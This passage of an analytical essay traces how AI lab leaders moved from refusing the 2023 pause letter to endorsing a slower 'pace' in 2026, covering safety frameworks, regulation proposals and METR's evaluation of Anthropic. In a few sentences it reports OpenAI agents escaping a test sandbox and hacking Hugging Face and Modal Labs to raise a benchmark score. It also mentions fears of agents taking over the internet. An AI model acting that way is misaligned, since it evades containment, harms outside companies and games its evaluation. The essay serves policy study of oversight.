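None of the three lab leaders offered to pause if the others did. The letter called for a joint pause, so such an offer would have meant accepting its terms and leaving the organisers to find the other participants. In a separate Q&A, the Future of Life Institute said the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train such models. In April Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. If so, a conditional promise would have required very little change to OpenAI's plans over those six months, and would have put pressure on Google to make one too.

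### Hassabis's reasons for refusing

Hassabis later told Mallaby why he had refused. He said a six-month moratorium "doesn't help". It would be useless for only the signatories to stop, because the whole world would have to pause, including China, and he asked who would have monitored that. He also thought a pause could have made things worse. If it lasted ten years while chips and data centres kept improving, a young prodigy in a parents' garage would end up with a home computer as powerful as a data centre, and the race after the pause would be "insane". He said there was at least some hope in 2023, because there were only a few leading actors and they all knew each other.

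Hassabis's points about monitoring and China are reasonable, but they apply equally to the pause near the gray zone that he had suggested to Hannah Fry a year earlier. That pause would also need China to take part and someone to check compliance, and labs would be more tempted to cheat because they would be closer to AGI. He had not explained how either condition could be met. The letter's organisers hadn't either, but their request did include both verification and full participation.

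Hassabis's hardware argument is stronger for longer pauses. Suppose the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years. Labs would get about 15% more for their money after six months, and about 2.3 times as much after the three years of checks he suggested at Asilomar. After ten years they would get 16 times as much, but a home computer would still be far weaker than a data centre with thousands of processors, unless AI software had also become much more efficient. His objection is therefore weaker against the letter's six-month pause than against his own earlier idea, especially since a sudden jump in computing power would be more dangerous near AGI. OpenAI's yearly limit would partly avoid the problem, because labs would keep using some of the better hardware as it arrived.

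Hassabis was right that a few leading labs can coordinate more easily than many labs can, but if he expected more labs to join the race later, that was a reason to reach some agreement in 2023.

In the reasons that Mallaby quotes, he did not argue that March 2023 was too early for a pause. That argument would have made his refusal consistent with what he told Fry. GPT-4 had shown none of his three signs of the gray zone, and he had always thought that researchers needed advanced systems to study.

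Google had no public model as strong as GPT-4, so the refusal doesn't look like an attempt to protect a lead. A pause that everyone respected would have given Google six months to catch up. Hassabis may have doubted that OpenAI would respect one, or Google may have wanted to overtake OpenAI rather than just match it.

### Musk signs and starts xAI

Musk signed the letter while he was setting up a new AI company. He was the sole director of X.AI when it registered in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The letter has the date 22 March, so the company existed at least 13 days before he signed. By mid-April he had also bought thousands of powerful processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter, the social network he owned, according to a report that Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company*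 (2023) cites. He announced xAI to the public on 12 July, the date of Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*

During the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer for OpenAI asked him why he hadn't disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the open letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of signatories. Robertson, a journalist covering the trial, wrote that Musk had signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but the Nevada filing shows that he had already incorporated it, which makes the lawyer's question harder to answer.

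The pause would have hardly slowed Musk, because it covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and xAI had no model yet. OpenAI would have had to wait six months while he hired staff and bought chips. He had also not mentioned OpenAI when he spoke to the US governors in 2017.

However, Musk had been calling for regulation since 2014, so he didn't invent the worry to help xAI. NBC San Diego reported that on the day he launched the company, he said he would "press pause" on digital superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he had decided to build an AI that was good. He had said in June that he never thought anyone would agree to the pause. Musk asked for a pause while preparing to race, which is what someone would do if they wanted every developer to be careful but didn't trust the others, or if they had started late and wanted time to catch up.

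### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 people signed it, but none of Meta's leaders did.

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had thought hard about it. He would have liked another sentence about the benefits of AI, but he thought credible people needed to oppose the idea that there was no risk. He had in mind Yann LeCun of Meta, who was sure that there was a safe way to build AI and that people would therefore build it that way. Hassabis replied that nobody yet knew the safe way, and that even if LeCun built AI correctly, that would not stop "half the world" from building it wrongly.

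The statement gave Altman, Amodei and Hassabis less reason to think the others saw no danger, though it did not oblige anyone to slow down. They had no such reassurance about Meta or about Hassabis's superiors at Google.

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares safety research and good practice. It gave the labs a place to discuss common standards but could not enforce them.

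### What the labs wrote about careless rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The commitment did not depend on other developers doing the same, but a footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

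OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar frameworks, and all three companies have since explained in more detail how a careless rival would affect their own obligations.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches the High level in biology, for instance, if it can help someone with basic training create a known biological threat. It reaches the Critical level in self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI says it will halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

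But OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also publicly announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that this framework was still the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks.

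Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has looser terms. When deciding whether to release a model that people might misuse, the company may consider what other public models can do. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, one more release probably adds little risk. The company may also treat its protection against theft as adequate if it matches the protection others give similar models. It does not promise to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change or stay ahead of the rival. Its general explanation is that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt them.

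Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In the version dated 8 July 2026, it separates what it plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

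Anthropic also added promises that depend on its competitors. These promises concern "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A rival has weaker safeguards** | May lower its own, but must say so and stay above the rival | May count the rival's weak safeguards as a reason that its own release adds little risk | Carries out its own plan, but not necessarily its recommendations for the industry |
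| **All close rivals can show that they have contained the risk** | No special promise | No special promise | Will match or exceed their efforts, and delay its models until it can |
| **The lab is clearly ahead** | No special promise | No special promise | Will delay its models until it has a strong case that they are safe, for as long as it has a significant lead |

The clauses about rivals with weak safeguards could gradually lower safeguards at other labs. For example, three labs might score 8 out of 10 for safeguards when a fourth releases an equally powerful model that scores 2. OpenAI could then drop to just above 2 if it judged that this would not meaningfully add to the risk, and Google DeepMind could match the fourth lab's security at 2. The least careful lab would have set the standard for everyone, although OpenAI says it wants to avoid a "race to the bottom". OpenAI would have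 to announce the change, so governments would at least know what was happening.

Anthropic's promises almost exactly match a player's strategy in an assurance game. Anthropic will be careful if its rivals are careful, or if it is so far ahead that they can't catch up. If at least one close rival is careless, it doesn't commit to being careful. Of the three labs' formal policies up to then, this came closest to offering a conditional slowdown.

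The promise is hard to trigger, though, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor that has such a model or will soon have one, and it admits that it will often lack enough information. If all the labs adopted the same policy and none could see the others' safety work, they would all keep going. Anthropic tries to address this by showing its own safety work in regular risk reports, some with outside reviewers. These reports may help rivals trust Anthropic, but they don't give Anthropic information about its rivals' safety work.

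The revision also removed a promise that rivals could have relied on. Anthropic had said it would stop at a certain point even if they did not, so they had less to fear from stopping first. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, where it pauses and careless rivals continue, has not yet arisen. It gave up the promise before keeping it required much sacrifice, since its stricter safeguards of May 2025 had proved manageable.

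Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the timing. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, no company could meet the strongest security standard Anthropic had considered, which is meant to stop the most capable foreign spies, without outside help.

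This last reason is the most convincing, because a lab that promises to do something impossible before continuing has in effect promised to stop permanently. The uncertainty about tests is an equally good reason to pause, since a careful lab might wait until it knew more. In April 2026 Anthropic did add that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises did not cover.

### The conversation at Davos

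In January 2026 Hassabis and Amodei discussed AGI on stage at Davos with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of *The Economist*. Hassabis still put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two years, or a little longer.

Hassabis said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" than even he predicted, so that society could get things right, but that this would need coordination. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline to his own. When Minton Beddoes pointed out that Amodei could just slow down, he said he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis,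 "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

In another interview at Davos that month, Hassabis agreed that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. This was plainer than his 2022 answer to Fry because he now specified who would have to take part.

These remarks are more significant because Hassabis believed that Google had returned to the top of the rankings, so it had more to lose from a pause than in 2023. But almost nobody expected the world to meet his condition, so he was unlikely to be held to his remarks. Minton Beddoes said a CERN-like organisation was "a million years" from the real world.

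Amodei thought he and Hassabis could reach an agreement because they trusted each other, which is what cooperation in an assurance game requires. He saw a different game with China, which he expected to cheat. This makes chip exports central to his argument, because a long American lead would let the two labs slow down without being overtaken. But he did not explain why OpenAI, xAI and Meta, which were also building advanced models, would join. A longer lead over China might also make American companies and politicians more eager to press their advantage than to use the extra time for safety.

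Neither man suggested a small first step they could have taken together, either. They could have agreed to let each other's safety teams inspect their strongest models, or to delay a release if both found the same danger. China's progress would have been a weak reason to refuse, because such steps would have taken only weeks.

A longer delay would have been expensive. Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year, to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025, and he linked the growth to better models. If that growth stopped for six months, revenue would be about a third of what the company had expected. Anthropic was also raising money from investors who presumably expected the growth to continue.

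Hassabis regretted some of the effects of competition on the field. He said at Davos that the industry was putting too little effort into work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He was sure that labs would solve the technical risks if they had enough time and the best minds worked together, but said that separate projects racing each other would make this much harder. He had told Mallaby that the atmosphere around AI was "like a gold rush" and "kind of vulgar". Hassabis, who ran one of the largest companies involved, said much less about what Google might give up to reduce the competition.

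### Amodei's and Hassabis's plans for regulation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for binding regulation of the most powerful models. Anthropic had previously supported laws that made companies disclose their safety work, because he thought the dangers were still too unclear for stricter rules. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that AI had become a serious threat to computer security.

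He based his plan on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Independent experts would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and planned to fund it substantially.

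These rules would bind Amodei's own company, Anthropic, which was prepared to pay to promote them, so the proposal is better evidence than a general wish for regulation. It is weaker evidence that he wanted a slower race, because the government's power would apply to releases, and a lab could keep training stronger models and using them internally while it waited for approval. Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might "perhaps relatively soon" resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He didn't say what those measures were, and he warned against getting ahead of the evidence.

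He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. He hoped the whole world would eventually join. The plan was closer to winning a race than to ending it, because the coalition would aim to stay ahead of the countries outside it until they joined.

Hassabis had been more cautious about new rules. In August 2024, he again backed a CERN-like project and said that regulation had to be "light-footed" because the technology changed so fast. He wanted governments to start by updating existing rules for areas such as health and transport, and thought further regulation might make sense in a couple of years.

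Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July 2026. He wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away. He thought people could deal with the technical risks if they gave themselves enough time, but "we aren't doing that", because companies and countries were in an extremely intense race.

He proposed a US standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. The industry would provide most of the funding. At first, labs with the strongest models would voluntarily share them for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models from any country would have to pass them before being offered in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate "a slowdown in development"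 among the leading labs.

That last power sets his plan apart from Amodei's. It also addresses some of Hassabis's objections to the 2023 letter, because the body would make someone responsible for monitoring and would cover every leading lab that wanted American customers. But a Chinese lab that did not need those customers could ignore the body, and Hassabis did not say what would happen to the computing power that built up during a slowdown.

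The body would also lack some of the information it needed. It would see models shortly before release, but a lab can use a powerful model internally for months before that, including to build the next one. To check whether a lab had slowed down, inspectors would have to see its training runs, as OpenAI's founders had suggested in 2023. Hassabis wrote that the body would act "if deemed necessary", but didn't say who would decide or on what grounds. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said he wanted a board with a majority of independent members, many of them leading scientists.

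The proposal seems to conflict with the doubts about boards that Hassabis had expressed to Mallaby. But the board he had wanted for DeepMind would have restrained only that company, and might have left it behind its rivals. A body with power over all the leading labs would not have that drawback, and might also give them legal protection under competition law.

The lab leaders had commercial reasons to want clear rules by then. In June the US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's strongest models overnight, and Anthropic took two and a half weeks to negotiate their release. OpenAI then agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to government-vetted partners until officials were satisfied. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A predictable 30-day review would disrupt Google less than a sudden ban, even if Hassabis had no wish to slow down.

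Hassabis had spent months discussing the plan privately with the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs. He told Axios that the lab leaders agreed with it "at a high level", so they may still have disagreed about the slowdown. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies publicly asked the US government for tools to pace AI development. Hassabis hoped to have the new body running by the end of the year, but he stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in August, so his successor would have to decide how much of the lab's work to share.

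## September to December 2026: the leaders endorse a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* to work with other countries on technical tools and forms of governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier", meaning limit how fast the capabilities of the strongest models advance. As Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees wanted ways to coordinate later and did not ask anyone to change speed yet.

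The letter launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei signed, as did Legg, Sutskever (by then head of the lab Safe Superintelligence) and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab. According to SmarterX, OpenAI and Anthropic both officially supported the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

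The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone might be safer going slower but a lab that slowed alone risked defeat. Both points are equally true of an assurance game, where the careful lab with a racing rival also gets 0.

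John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped create "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge helps most in an assurance game, where a lab may race only because it thinks its rivals expect it to race. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

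One lab had just slowed down without any such arrangement. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a pause in parts of OpenAI's work on its strongest models. Early in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios reported as a major advance. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved safety well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

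### Nine hours on 12 September

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the best-known leaders at three competing labs endorsed it the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times in US Eastern Time.

| Leader | Time | Words | Commitment for his own company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei** (Anthropic) | 10 a.m. | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic, whatever other labs do |
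| **Musk** (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 11 a.m. | "Dario is right" | None |
| **Altman** (OpenAI) | 12:30 p.m. | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Outside evaluators inside OpenAI |
| **Hassabis** (Google DeepMind) | 7 p.m. | "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment" | None |

None of the four gave a figure for how much his company would slow down. Hassabis added that the details needed to be worked out. He had stopped running Google DeepMind the month before, so even a firm promise from him would have needed the agreement of his successor and Google's chief executive.

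Musk signed the March 2023 letter and the other three did not. Berkowitz overlooks this in writing that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. It was new for all four to be publicly on the same side.

Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay may have been expensive, since an offering could have raised a lot of money, but companies also postpone offerings for financial reasons. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering that autumn.

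The leaders had political reasons to speak up. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a dire public warning, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If so, even a lab that didn't want to slow down would have had a reason to endorse the essay.

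### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face incident had also alarmed him. He thought a similar group of agents, no better behaved but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

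He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Hassabis had made a similar argument in 2018, when he said that systems worth experimenting on had only just appeared. Amodei believed that spending an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

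His plan had three steps, which labs and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading lab gives an outside team the sort of access its employees have. The team checks whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the lab trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
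2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

Amodei thought the most feasible agreement with China was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He expected it to be harder to get both sides to test models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left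 each country able to deter the other.

Embedded evaluators make it easier to check whether labs keep a later promise to slow down, though they do not slow anyone down by themselves. The leaders' earlier proposals had mostly left such checks to a future agency.

Amodei also set a limit on the second step. He wrote that if democracies slowed by more than the American lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. Suppose American labs would reach some dangerous level of capability in 12 months and Chinese labs in 18. The American labs could slow to two-thirds of their full speed and reach it at the same time as the Chinese labs. That would gain six months, half the shortest delay Amodei hoped for. A longer delay would require China to slow down too, or export controls on chips to slow it.

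In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrated it. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. The answers affect how much American labs can slow down. If falling a few months behind would do little harm, they could slow down by more than their lead.

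### Sacks's challenge

Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official with a large following in Silicon Valley, effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they did not, he wrote, their words would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, often at the expense of smaller competitors. According to Axios, Sacks repeated the charge in response to Amodei's second essay in November.

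The suspicion is reasonable. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares by telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A rule that holds every lab to the same speed also preserves the leader's position. And a large lab can more easily afford the staff and paperwork that evaluators require.

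But a lab seeking regulatory capture and a sincere lab in an assurance game might both fail Sacks's test by refusing to slow down alone. The sincere lab might refuse because it expects its rivals to keep racing. Passing the test is better evidence of a lab's motives, because a lab that only wanted favourable rules would have little reason to slow down before getting them.

The content of a proposed law is better evidence of capture. A company trying to protect itself would probably want one mild federal law that replaced stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. In November Amodei asked for roughly the opposite, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and said that obeying it should not protect AI companies from liability for harm. But he also wanted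 to keep chips from China, which would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors.

Part of the labs' answer to Sacks concerned competition law. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. An agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly looks much like an agreement to cut output, which competition law exists to prevent. But Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety.

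Both positions are defensible because they concern different actions. The law is an obstacle to a joint speed limit, and perhaps even to a public offer to slow down if others do. But a lab can admit evaluators, postpone a training run or delay a release without an agreement with a competitor, so the law is not a reason for any lab to keep its own pace.

### What METR measured inside Anthropic

On 5 November the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had invited METR in before Amodei's essay, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised.

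According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

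The main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress.

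METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The tests covered well-specified tasks with answers a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

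News reports such as Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) set this finding beside Amodei's call for a slowdown. But most of the year that METR measured came before his essay, and less than seven weeks of METR's visit came after it, so the result is poor evidence that Anthropic ignored its chief executive's advice. It supports his first reason for giving that advice, and it shows that halving Anthropic's speed would only have returned it to roughly its pace of 2024 and 2025.

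The result also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. In July Anthropic had promised to match its rivals' precautions, under certain conditions, once it had models that could help double the pace of AI progress. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it has multiplied the pace at Anthropic by about 1.7. Given the uncertainty, the true figure could easily be above 2.

Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July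 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He called METR's work a good illustration of why evaluators were a good idea and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, according to WGAU's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

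It also shows their limits. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other AI developers. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Knowing that division would have been among the best ways to tell whether a lab was pacing itself.

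Anthropic's explanation for the redactions suggests that evidence that convinces a rival you have slowed down may also show it how to go faster. Evaluators can partly solve this by seeing the evidence and publishing only their conclusion, but then rivals have to trust the evaluators. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, a risk that a body with a legal right of entry would not face.

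### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's second essay

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company wanted time to improve its security. Anthropic had also begun waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

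These steps did not depend on what rivals did, so they amount to a small unilateral slowdown. Even if Anthropic had made no progress for six weeks, a company moving at 1.9 times its old speed would still have made almost 1.7 times as much progress over a full year as before. In practice, Anthropic could keep improving its existing models.

The delay does not seem to have upset investors. Citing Reuters, Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. A delay is convincing evidence that a lab prefers a slower pace if it requires a sacrifice that a lab without that preference would not make, and it is hard to see much sacrifice here. Outsiders also can't easily tell a delay for safety from one the engineers needed anyway.

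Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He proposed a law with five parts:

- **Risk assessments**, which labs would have to carry out.
- **Testing and auditing** by outsiders.
- **Embedded evaluators** in every leading lab.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it used a much stronger model to help build the next one.
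- **Pacing**, including a government power to block risky training.

The last two parts would restrict training and internal use, which his June plan did not restrict. The November plan is also much stricter than Anthropic's own practice. Anthropic waits 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants for everyone. A leader in an assurance game might well accept a short delay alone and a long one if rivals had to accept it too. A leader in a prisoner's dilemma might do the same if he wanted a law strict enough to stop everybody.

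Amodei admitted a tension in Anthropic's strategy. He wanted a "race to the top", in which a successful, careful company leads others to copy its safety practices. This strategy works best for a company in front, but being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was therefore running two races at once and drawing others into both. He thought this was a bad tradeoff because he believed even Anthropic's safety practices were woefully inadequate, especially since Amodei conceded that a company can set an example from second place.

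### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them. Of the three leaders who endorsed the September essay, he made the most concrete public commitment. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators by November, and a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

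OpenAI's progress doesn't look slower than Anthropic's. In November, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. METR used a different measure at Anthropic, so this does not mean that OpenAI's models were improving seven times as fast. Most of the 2026 period also came before September. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 by late November, and told Axios that month that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

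Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had promised nothing specific in September, so there was no promise to judge their later conduct against. The Next Web reported that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November and that Google did not. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so Google's absence is weak evidence of whether it would accept a binding rule.

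### Whether the gray zone has arrived

In 2022 Hassabis named three signs of the gray zone, the period before AGI when he thought a pause might be right. He also said making AI safe was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved in November 2026.

One sign, **a truly original idea**, has very probably appeared. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so the proof presumably needed something they had missed. In October an internal Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions in computer science about how fast certain problems can be solved. The researchers Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened its proof. It is less clear whether OpenAI's agents had an original idea when they solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the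 company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

**A new scientific theory that ends up holding.** A mathematical proof does not meet this condition, because a scientific theory makes claims about the world that observations could contradict. If Hassabis would count a major theorem as a theory, AI has met the condition several times, and confirmation didn't take years because a computer can check a proof. If he would not, the mathematical results of 2026 don't show whether AI can meet it.

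People had posed all of these problems, most of them decades earlier, so none was a problem of the AI's own that it wanted to solve. The agents in the Hugging Face incident came closer in one respect, because they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, but they did it to score well on a test that people had set. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

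AI has shown one of the three signs, or two on a generous reading. Hassabis never said whether all three had to appear, but he wanted to stop raising performance as AI approached the gray zone, so a lab that waits for the last sign would pause too late. By his measure, it is time to decide on a pause.

No lab has done what Hassabis described to Fry. Amodei wrote, in an essay Hassabis endorsed, that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In July 2026 Hassabis had proposed that a standards body might coordinate a slowdown, a milder measure than the pause he described in 2022. He may think the signs have not yet appeared, or that a full stop is no longer practical when so many companies are close to the frontier. The scientific part of his idea has become easier, since AI that can prove famous conjectures might also help mathematicians prove things about AI, though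 they would still have to specify exactly what they wanted to prove.

### What the autumn adds to the three games

Before September, the evidence for an assurance game came from scattered remarks, many of them private. Then leaders from four competing labs said publicly, on the same day, that they wanted a slower pace. Anyone who believed them could rule out Deadlock, in which a lab prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. Rivals also had less reason to fear that Musk or Altman saw no danger.

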